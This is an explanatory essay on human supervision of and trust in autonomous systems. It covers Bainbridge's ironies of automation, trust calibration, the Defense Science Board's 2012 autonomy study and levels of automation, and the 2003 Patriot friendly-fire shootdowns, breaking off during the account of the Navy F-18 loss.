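# Human factors engineering for autonomous systems that people supervise and trust

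## Why an autonomous system still depends on people

Human factors engineering means designing systems around what people can perceive, decide and do, and testing those systems with real users. Its main tools, according to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), are training, procedures, design and automation itself.

An autonomous system is a machine that can carry on with a task for some time and adjust to changes in its surroundings without anyone steering it. People still launch, limit, watch, correct and repair it. How well it works depends a good deal on how those people behave and how far they trust it. Autonomy also comes in degrees and varies by function. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) describes a range from manual control, through software that only recommends, to operation with no human intervention, and predicts that many functions will move along it as circumstances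 change. A 2012 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that there are no fully autonomous systems.

### The work a patrol drone leaves for people

A small drone that patrols the fence of a supply depot might take off on a timetable, follow a route, steer around obstacles and send an alert when its software classifies a shape on camera as a person. No one flies it by hand, but people choose its route, its minimum height and the wind speed above which it stays on the ground, and a guard watches the alerts. When the camera picks up an unclear shape lying against the fence, the guard has to decide whether it is an intruder or a sheep. If the satellite signal drops out beside a main road, the guard has to take the controls and land. Between patrols, a technician changes the battery and tries to find out why one motor is running hot.

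The engineer Thomas Sheridan listed five functions that operators typically keep in all kinds of automated systems: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from experience. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence, describes them as nested loops. Monitoring is the innermost loop and repeats from minute to minute. When operators find a problem, they intervene, which usually leads back to teaching. For example, a guard who has cancelled four alerts about the same bush tells the software to ignore it. The outermost loop runs from learning to planning, as when the depot's manager decides to move the route because of a month of alerts. Sheridan's list covers only operators, so it leaves out the technician.

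In this arrangement, called supervisory control, the machine runs the task while a person sets goals, watches and steps in. Sheridan's interest in it grew out of spaceflight. A signal can take minutes or hours to reach a distant craft, so controllers on Earth cannot steer it in real time, and Sheridan proposed dividing the control between them and the systems on board. In the basic diagram, the person deals with one computer, which takes commands and gives advice. That computer directs another, which runs the process. The depot guard therefore deals with the drone only through a computer, except when taking the controls, as in the landing beside the road. In normal operation, the guard knows about the hot motor only if a designer put motor temperature on the screen.

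### In the loop and on the loop

Suppose the drone can leave its route to follow an intruder. With a person in the loop, it must wait for the guard's approval, so if the guard is out of the room, the drone stays on its route along the fence and the intruder gets away. With a person on the loop, the drone follows unless the guard stops it, perhaps within ten seconds. If the guard is out of the room, it may follow a delivery driver down a public road. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan call these arrangements management by consent and management by exception. The practical difference between them is what happens when the person does nothing. They are steps five and six on Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation.

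Neither label guarantees effective supervision. A guard who approves every request without looking is only nominally in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. A veto is useful only if ten seconds is long enough to notice the message, work out what the drone is following and press the button. Nahavandi (2017) adds in *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* that an on-the-loop system can be fully autonomous if its supervisors let it perform a function alone. Whether anyone is in charge of the drone can therefore change from one day to the next without any change to the drone or its software.

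### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Designers have to decide which tasks the person does, which the machine does and which they share. Engineers call this function allocation. In 1951 Paul Fitts proposed giving each task to whichever does it better. A later, simpler rule, which Hawley and colleagues associate with Chapanis in 1970, gives the machine every task it can do and leaves the rest to people.

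In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined the work that automation leaves to people, mostly in process plants but with some examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator's role. The designer can automate only what can be specified in advance, which tends to be the routine part of the work. The operator keeps "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", and since nobody chose those tasks to go together, they may not add up to a sensible job. At the depot, for example, the software flies the straight legs in fair weather, and the guard is left with the landing beside the road.

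Taking manual control requires skill, but someone who only monitors an automated system gets no practice. Bainbridge gives the example of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another. An experienced operator makes very few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value, while a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a screen may control the plant like a novice. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but they are likely to be neither.

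Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often. Bainbridge held that operators come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching does little without practical exercises. She reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have had those skills.

Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Researchers now call this kind of knowledge situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses her definition. A guard who looks up at an alarm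 has little situation awareness and does not have fifteen minutes to build it. This leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who only monitor a system notice its failures late and take control back poorly.

The guard can watch closely for only so long. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for a rare event over a long time, and Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies, wrote that it is impossible for even a highly motivated person to maintain it for more than about half an hour. Hawley and colleagues give the same figure from a later source but call the task difficult, which is probably the safer word. An alarm can monitor for the event instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log is a traditional but weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

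Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. The plant's owner installed the computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, but expects the operator to make sure it decides correctly. Nobody can recheck such decisions in real time, so the operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. It is hard to see why human judgement should be good enough for that if it was not good enough to make the decisions.

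Good automatic control can also hide a fault. If one of the drone's motors weakens, the autopilot drives the others harder and the drone stays level, so the guard sees nothing unusual until the autopilot has no reserve power left. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor their own readings for unusual changes.

Bainbridge also recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. She suggested that the machine shut itself down where stopping is simple and inexpensive, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a pace and by a method the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Neither simulators nor written procedures can cover a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge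 found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* criticises the whole field for treating human variability as a liability when few of the field's own solutions would work without it. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

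The article reports no experiment of its own, and parts of it rest on reasoning rather than evidence. But later researchers have repeatedly reached much the same conclusion. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) summarises the "automation conundrum" that Endsley described after reviewing four decades of research: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

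Better automation can make a system safer even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of failures. In an invented example, a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisor catches 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. An improved version fails 10 times a year, and the supervisor, now bored and out of practice, catches half, so 5 get through. But if the improved version still fails 40 times a year, 20 get through, twice as many as with the original. The supervisor's miss rate has risen fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so the machine's failures have to fall by more than a factor of five for fewer to get through. Bainbridge's argument does not establish whether a particular system meets that condition. She cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

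### Trust, misuse and disuse

Much of what a supervisor does depends on trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter, since a guard who could check every alert without any effort, or who had nothing to lose from a wrong one, would not need trust. The paper also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A guard may trust the automatic landing system and still land by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

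In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the standard terms for two kinds of inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also called it abuse when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on the people involved, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. Bainbridge had described the same problem in 1983.

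Disuse often has a reasonable cause. Parasuraman and Riley blame false alarms, and point out that designers often forget to consider how rare the event is. Suppose the drone's camera picks up 1,000 shapes in a week, of which 2 are intruders, and the software labels 95% of shapes correctly. It will probably flag both intruders, but also about 50 animals, bushes and shadows, so 25 of every 26 alerts will be false. A guard who learns that most alerts are false and stops answering them will miss the real intruders.

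### Calibration by day and by night

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in the situation at hand. Trusting it more than that (over-trust) can lead to misuse, and trusting it less (under-trust) can lead to disuse. Suppose the drone's software labels shapes as people or animals and is right 95% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night. A guard with a good night-vision screen is right 80% of the time at any hour. Assume that about half the shapes are people and that all errors are equally serious. Over 100 shapes by day and 100 at night, the guard's choices would give the following results.

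| What the guard does | Errors by day | Errors at night | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the software's label | 5 | 40 | 77.5% |
| Always uses own judgement | 20 | 20 | 80% |
| Accepts the software by day, own judgement at night | 5 | 20 | 87.5% |
| Own judgement by day, accepts the software at night | 20 | 40 | 70% |

The guard should rely on the software by day and not at night. A guard who knows only that the software is right 77.5% of the time on average, slightly less often than the guard, seems to have a reason to ignore it altogether, but ignoring it by day leads to 15 extra errors in every 100 shapes. This guard's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it does not follow the machine's abilities from one function, or one moment, to the next.

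How much people trust automation is therefore different from how well their trust matches its reliability. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. They suggest tentatively that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. By contrast, in the computer model in Kalluri's *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust and the lowest task success, 33.4%. The simulated people follow rules that Kalluri wrote, so the result shows that trust can fail to match reliability in principle, but it is little evidence of how often this happens at work.

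The guard's task is harder in practice than in the table, for two reasons. The first is brittleness: the software performs well in expected conditions but fails suddenly outside them. The guard can see that night has fallen, but the software's accuracy might also collapse in light fog, or when an intruder carries a ladder, and the guard may have no way of knowing. The second is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to miss what it did not flag, despite evidence against it. In the table, the guard is right 80% of the time whatever label the software gives. If the label appears on the screen before the guard has looked at the shape, the guard's judgement is no longer independent, and at night it will lean towards a source that is wrong four times in ten.

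Lee and See recommend giving people more than a track record on which to base their trust. They name three bases for trust: how the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be volatile. A guard who knows that the drone's software learned from daytime pictures can doubt it on the first bad night, while a guard who has seen only its record needs several bad nights before doubting it.

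## The Defense Science Board study that found no fully autonomous systems, 2012

Between 2001 and 2011, the number of drones deployed by the US armed forces grew from 54 to nearly 8,000. In March 2010 the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition asked the Defense Science Board for a plan to realise the potential of autonomy on the battlefield "as rapidly and efficiently as possible". The board was to look for missed opportunities, weaknesses that an enemy could exploit and whatever was holding autonomy back, including "failures of imagination". The under secretary evidently assumed that the forces should use more autonomy.

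The Defense Science Board set up a task force led by Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Draper Laboratory. The other members were mostly academics, retired generals and admirals, and employees of weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The task force heard briefings, visited sites and read the research, but ran no experiments. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), is therefore based on the judgement of experts who had little reason to be hostile to autonomy.

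### Working software that the forces did not use

The board concluded that the forces were neglecting functions that already worked: automatic take-off and landing, flying between set points on a map, planning a route, and returning to base after losing the radio link. Soldiers often needed two people for one small drone, one to fly it and one to watch the raw video, although a laptop of the time could have planned the flight and flagged objects of interest. The board thought that with such software, one part-time operator could look after several drones. Teams with ground robots often sent a second robot just so the operator could see what the first one's arm was doing.

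Some of this happened because the forces had rushed prototypes to Iraq and Afghanistan. No autonomous unmanned system had completed formal operational testing before its release, and many troops first learned to use the machines in combat. Crews of the Predator, an armed drone that the Air Force flew by satellite link, had no high-fidelity simulator. The Air Force took ten months to train a crew member for a job that the Army taught in three.

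The board also blamed poor design. Manufacturers concentrated on the vehicle and often treated its autonomy software as something to add later. In many cases only the original contractor could change that software, which slowed improvements. Designers also neglected displays that would show operators what a machine was doing and why. Without them, a crew may not be able to tell whether the machine is still following the mission's priorities, which gives them good reason to fly it by hand.

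The board described the resulting lack of trust as doubt that a system's autonomous functions "will operate as intended in all situations". No real system meets that standard, and an operator who refused to rely on an untested prototype may have judged it correctly. Such trust is low but calibrated, and the remedy is a better machine. The board did not measure trust or compare it with reliability, so it is unclear from the study how much of the disuse was a mistake. The strongest case that it was a mistake is automatic take-off and landing, which the board said was making flights safer for the organisations that used it. The board estimated that automating both could also have saved 30% of the Predator's operating costs.

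### Sheridan's levels and the board's objections

Sheridan and William Verplank defined levels of automation in the 1970s, giving people a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment. The best-known version is from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. MITRE, a US research organisation, reprints it in *Automation in Aviation*. A paraphrase follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
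|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
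| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

By 2012 the armed services, and even groups within a single service, were spending time and money on their own definitions of autonomy. They were also basing development plans on levels of autonomy, so a programme might aim to move a vehicle from level 4 to level 6 and count that as progress. The Defense Science Board thought this misread Sheridan, who had meant the levels as a description rather than a series of goals, and it recommended that the Pentagon stop using them.

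One objection was that a machine rarely has a single level. Suppose the depot drone is following an intruder. Its autopilot corrects for gusts of wind without alerting anyone, which is somewhere near the top of the scale. The drone left its route because the guard did not veto the pursuit within ten seconds, which is level 6. The guard alone decides whether to call the police, which is level 1. It makes little sense to assign one level to the whole drone, and the level of any one function may be different ten minutes later.

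The board also argued that levels of autonomy focus attention on the computer. An engineer whose milestone is a drone that can follow people will work on tracking software, and may never ask what the guard needs to see to supervise a pursuit. When something unforeseen happens that the machine can't handle, the people supervising it can't see what they need to, so the organisation adds staff to compensate. The board added that a scale ending in a fully independent machine encourages commanders to fear uncontrolled autonomy.

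These are good objections to one way of using levels, but they are weaker against the research behind the levels. The 2000 paper divided work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each stage its own level. Its scheme could already describe a drone that gathers pictures automatically and leaves the decision to the guard. The board also claimed that planning by levels produces brittle machines, which is plausible, but it did not compare programmes that planned by levels with those that did not.

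### Who does what, and at which point in the mission

Instead of levels, the board proposed that designers make function allocation explicit for each echelon, meaning each rank in the chain of command that uses the system. A pilot or sensor operator controls the vehicle. A section leader plans the mission, coordinates several vehicles and changes the plan when something fails. A mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies.

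When the board looked at drones this way, it found most of the autonomy at the lowest echelon. Software flew the aircraft between points on a map, but commanders' staffs still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although computers are well suited to that kind of scheduling. Adding autonomy at one echelon also creates work at the others. For example, if the depot drone can leave the fence to follow an intruder, the guard's manager needs a rule about who watches the fence in the meantime.

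Designers should then repeat the exercise for each phase of the mission. Before and during take-off, software can help to plan the route and set limits on what the aircraft may do alone. During the flight, it can monitor for failures and for changes that make the plan obsolete. At the end, it can bring the aircraft home, land it and sort the data. The board found that most of the effort had gone into the uneventful middle of the mission, when the aircraft follows its planned route and people find it easiest to supervise.

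### Five trade-offs

The third part of the framework deals with the side effects of autonomy. The board compared autonomy to a balloon. More autonomy expands what a system can do, but the balloon can burst if designers ignore any of five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Benefit | Unintended consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in others | More precise results in situations that designers understand | More brittleness |
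| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Better use of computing power | The system sticks to a wrong plan or struggles to revise it |
| Impact | Central against distributed control | Decisions at the most suitable echelon | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | A choice between covering a wide area and seeing detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | More trust, because people can match risks to goals and circumstances | Breakdown of collaboration and coordination |

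Fitness concerns brittleness. An algorithm tuned more closely to the conditions its designers modelled may cope less well with others. The board listed warning signs, including occasional surprising breakdowns and higher staffing or training costs than the developer promised. It also linked new kinds of failure in more autonomous equipment to deaths from friendly fire, citing research on the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

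A planner saves computing power by relying on assumptions, so it may not detect when they stop being true. The depot drone could keep patrolling a stretch of fence that builders took down that morning. If the guard notices, the quick method that produced the original route may be unable to find a good new one, so the guard improvises and may forget the minimum height over the road.

The trade-off the board called "impact" is about where decisions are made. A drone on a secret mission may need to make more decisions on board. But people find it hard to keep track of many machines that decide for themselves, and they miss side effects. If people make the decisions centrally instead, they can end up micromanaging every vehicle. Both approaches require staff to coordinate the vehicles.

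Perspectives are a problem because a camera that shows one doorway in detail misses the rest of the street, and adding cameras to fix this creates more video that someone has to watch. The board reported that the growth in Predator data had required 30% more analysts, yet that only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. It expected new wide-area cameras to raise the number of analysts per patrol from 19 to as many as 2,000 if working methods stayed the same.

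Responsibility is the vaguest of the five. If the machine reliably handles immediate tasks such as landing, the crew can think about the mission, and their trust grows. If designers divide the tasks badly, the crew spends its time managing the machine, and when something goes wrong, each unit blames another or calls it human error.

The trade-offs work best as a checklist. They have no units, so a designer can't use them to calculate how much precision to give up for a given gain in resilience. The board wanted someone to develop a formal measure of brittleness.

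### Why one patrol could need 170 people

The board's main example of the fitness trade-off is the growth of drone patrols. Planners originally expected drones to do reconnaissance and find targets on about 20 orbits, or combat air patrols, each keeping one place covered around the clock. Demand then grew to 85 patrols, with several sensors working together, which was more than the designers had provided for. The board wrote that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single patrol. The Air Force was flying about 57 patrols at the time. If every patrol had needed 170 people, 57 patrols would have needed about 9,700 people and 85 would have needed about 14,500.

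Few of the 170 people were flying aircraft. Keeping one seat filled all week takes 168 hours, or just over four people working 40 hours each. One pilot's seat and one sensor operator's seat require eight or nine people, before leave and training. Some patrols needed more crew, but most of the staff must have been doing other jobs. According to the board, about a third of the people supporting Air Force drones were processing sensor data, and others maintained the aircraft. Even a perfect autopilot would have eliminated only a small share of the jobs, so the board also recommended software that monitors the aircraft's health and helps analysts with the video.

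The board attributed the staffing largely to the way the drones were designed. Engineers had built the early drones as remotely operated demonstrators, without much thought about which tasks to delegate to the computer. When crews used them in new ways, the machines proved brittle, and commanders added people to work around the problems. This explanation is probably right, but a harder mission would have needed more people with any design, and the board did not separate the two causes. It also warned against the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anyone else's work.

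### The case for keeping levels

Levels of automation are still in use. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, although it does not present these levels as a specification for designers. Endsley defended the idea of levels in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (2018), part of a debate about whether such scales had been useful. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, she treats the level as one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when.

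Her position is closer to the board's than it first appears. The board's framework does away with a single level for the whole vehicle, but each function still needs one. A designer who follows the framework and gives the drone the job of pursuing intruders must still decide whether the drone waits for the guard's approval (level 5) or goes unless the guard objects (level 6).

There is also experimental evidence that the choice of level matters. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people controlled a changing situation with different mixtures of human and computer work. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. People and computers also did worse at generating options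 together than either did alone. This last result casts doubt on the board's tendency to assume that collaboration between people and machines produces the best results.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked automation by degree, which rises when the computer takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of gathering information, or reaches a higher level within a stage. A higher degree of automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it worsened situation awareness and recovery when the automation failed.

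This is much the same conflict as the board's fitness trade-off, and the evidence for it comes from research on the levels that the board wanted to abandon. A designer cannot choose a level from this finding alone, since the choice depends on how often the automation fails and how much harm a slow recovery would do. A few minutes of confusion might lead to the loss of a drone at a depot, but in air defence it could lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew.

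Some researchers doubt that such results apply outside the laboratory. Kaber was concerned that individual experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results. In reply, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data could be used to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones because their behaviour emerges from unforeseeable interactions, and they preferred to build design principles from particular observations. The board arrived at its trade-offs in roughly this way. The effect that Onnasch and colleagues found probably has the same direction in real workplaces, since Bainbridge expected something similar in process plants in 1983, but its size may well be different.

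### Three readings of "no fully autonomous systems"

The Defense Science Board told commanders that "there exist no fully autonomous systems", just as there are no fully autonomous troops. The statement about systems can mean at least three different things.

The board's finding could mean that people set every system's limits. This is true because, as the board pointed out, a program can act only with the information, time and algorithms it has, and its designers determine these. But people also set a landmine's limits, so the claim offers little reassurance about what a machine will do within its own. A soldier also acts within limits that other people set, and can still shoot the wrong person. If the machine learns while in use, its designers may set its limits without knowing what it will later do within them.

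The finding could also mean that people keep every system running. This also seems true over a system's whole life, and the work can take many people, such as the 170 behind one patrol. The board described one Navy ground station for small satellites as "completely automated", but presumably someone still repairs it. During a single mission, however, a machine can operate for some time without help. The board noted that secret surveillance may require this for days or weeks.

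The board told commanders that humans supervise all systems "to some degree". If this means that people watch every system while it acts, it is false. The board itself described machines that take over a whole mission while the person responsible does other work until the machines return. A weapon that nobody can recall is an even clearer exception.

In November 2012, four months after the board published its study, the Pentagon issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) summarises its three categories. With semi-autonomous weapons, an operator selects the targets. With human-supervised weapons, an operator can stop an attack. Autonomous weapons, once activated, "can select and engage targets without human intervention". The directive did not ban this last category but required a much more rigorous review before anyone could develop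 such weapons.

Some autonomous weapons may have a radio link that lets an operator call off the attack. A missile that searches an area for enemy radar might have no such link. People would have chosen the search area, and may have fitted a mechanism that destroys the missile if it finds nothing. Others would have maintained it until launch. After launch, nobody could see, approve or veto its choice of target. If a friendly ship switched on a similar radar in the area a minute later, the crew that fired the missile would have no way to stop it if it found the ship.

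The board's definition of autonomy is more useful here than its slogan. The board called a function autonomous if people had delegated it to the machine. By that definition, the missile finds and attacks a target autonomously, although people decide whether to launch it. A commander who has heard only that people supervise every system could easily assume that somebody can stop the missile after launch.

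### What the board added on trust in 2016

When nobody can step in, the decision to trust a machine has to be right at launch. In 2012 the Defense Science Board wrote about trust mostly as something operators lacked, and asked for training to build it. Training that raises trust without making the machine more reliable can produce over-trust. In 2016 the board still wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but it distinguished trust from trustworthiness and warned that both over-trust and under-trust lead people to misuse systems.

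The board argued that designers must make a system trustworthy for its intended missions and give people a way to tell during use whether it is still working within its competence. It listed six barriers to this. A machine may have different sensors from its human teammates and reach its conclusions in a very different way. It may fail to detect that its battery is low or that an enemy is feeding it a false satellite signal. People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, correct it or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. The interface may be too slow for an urgent situation.

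People and machines may also be working toward different goals. The board wrote that this happened in many of the airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation. For example, the pilots might be trying to stay on the approach path to the runway while the flight computer was set to abandon the landing and climb away. Training helps, but the board thought future machines might also need more information about what their operators want.

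It is harder to warn people that the machine has left the conditions it was designed for. The software first has to recognise that this has happened, and brittle software may not. If light fog makes the depot drone mistake a person for a sheep, the fog may also keep it from detecting that anything is wrong with its picture. An independent check, such as a separate visibility sensor, would help with fog but not with a problem that nobody had thought of.

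The sixth barrier is that some machines learn. When a machine changes with experience, the tests it passed before delivery and its supervisors' expectations both go out of date. The board therefore wanted testing to continue for as long as a system is in service, with independent teams looking for weaknesses at every stage. It also suggested giving human teammates a record of the machine's training and experience, much as a new commander uses a soldier's rank and service history to judge roughly what to expect. The guard at the depot, for example, might benefit most from learning that the drone has never flown in fog.

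## Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

Before 2003, tests had shown that the software of the US Army's Patriot air defence system could mistake aircraft for missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of military accidents, reports that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in crews' training. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting no one. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover.

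A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station, a compartment on a truck where two soldiers sit side by side at radar screens. The battery reports to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries.

### Where the automatic mode came from

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks objects in the air, classifies them and picks out the threats, but it fires only if an operator approves, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

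In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls asking one of the manufacturer's engineers where the rules for its automatic mode came from. The engineer said they were adapted from the rules for Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to fire, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a nuclear war, in which people would accept very high risks. But Patriot covers lower, more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also had few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where a crew could influence an engagement without taking it over.

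When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported this instruction because the mode's rules proved too brittle for use against ordinary aircraft. The Army then upgraded Patriot to shoot at short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for people to take part in every step. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army left the war convinced that the mode worked.

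The evidence for that success was weak. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with intercepting 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation later put the number at no more than 4 of 47. Hawley wrote the first version of the primer in 1992 to warn the Army against relying on automatic fire, but the officials he spoke to did not act. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

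### The British Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq had just started its descent towards its base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew had reason to think they were the target.

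The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, explains how Patriot mistook the jet for an anti-radiation missile. The system's software recognised these missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria covered the many types in use around the world, instead of only the few that Iraq might have, and were broad enough to include a descending jet.

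The battery then sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. The RAF had procedures for flying without IFF, but the airmen had no sign that it had failed, so they did not know to follow them. Bainbridge had asked in 1983 for automatic systems that fail obviously.

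All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft was due.

The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification as a missile to its destruction. These figures may cover different parts of the same sequence. The RAF estimate is probably the best guide to how long the crew had to decide, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements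 from both countries.

The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They launched a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The inquiry found that the crew had followed their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

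A requirement for human approval might not have saved the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified target. They do not say which incidents, but the Ministry of Defence describes a crew deciding to launch, which fits this pattern.

### The Navy F-18, 2 April

Even before the invasion, Patriot crews were seeing missiles that did not exist. The television reporter Robert Riggs, who was living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, watched soldiers prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of the manufacturer burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down an F-18. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) also cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had similar trouble before the war and that nobody told the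 units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

The likely cause was the number of radars operating close together. Ding explains that when neighbouring Patriot radars followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. Soldiers called these "ghost" missiles. Riggs found that the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them for practice.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the control system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Doing so became an improvised way to approve a shot, though the word "ready" did not make that clear.

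On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F-18 from central Iraq back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was among the targets. The operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

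The second report was weaker evidence than it seemed. Two reports make an error much less likely if each radar errs independently, but the same fault can produce both reports if interference between radars creates the false track. Riggs's sources added that the track did not look like earlier false ones. It had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on the second battery's own position.

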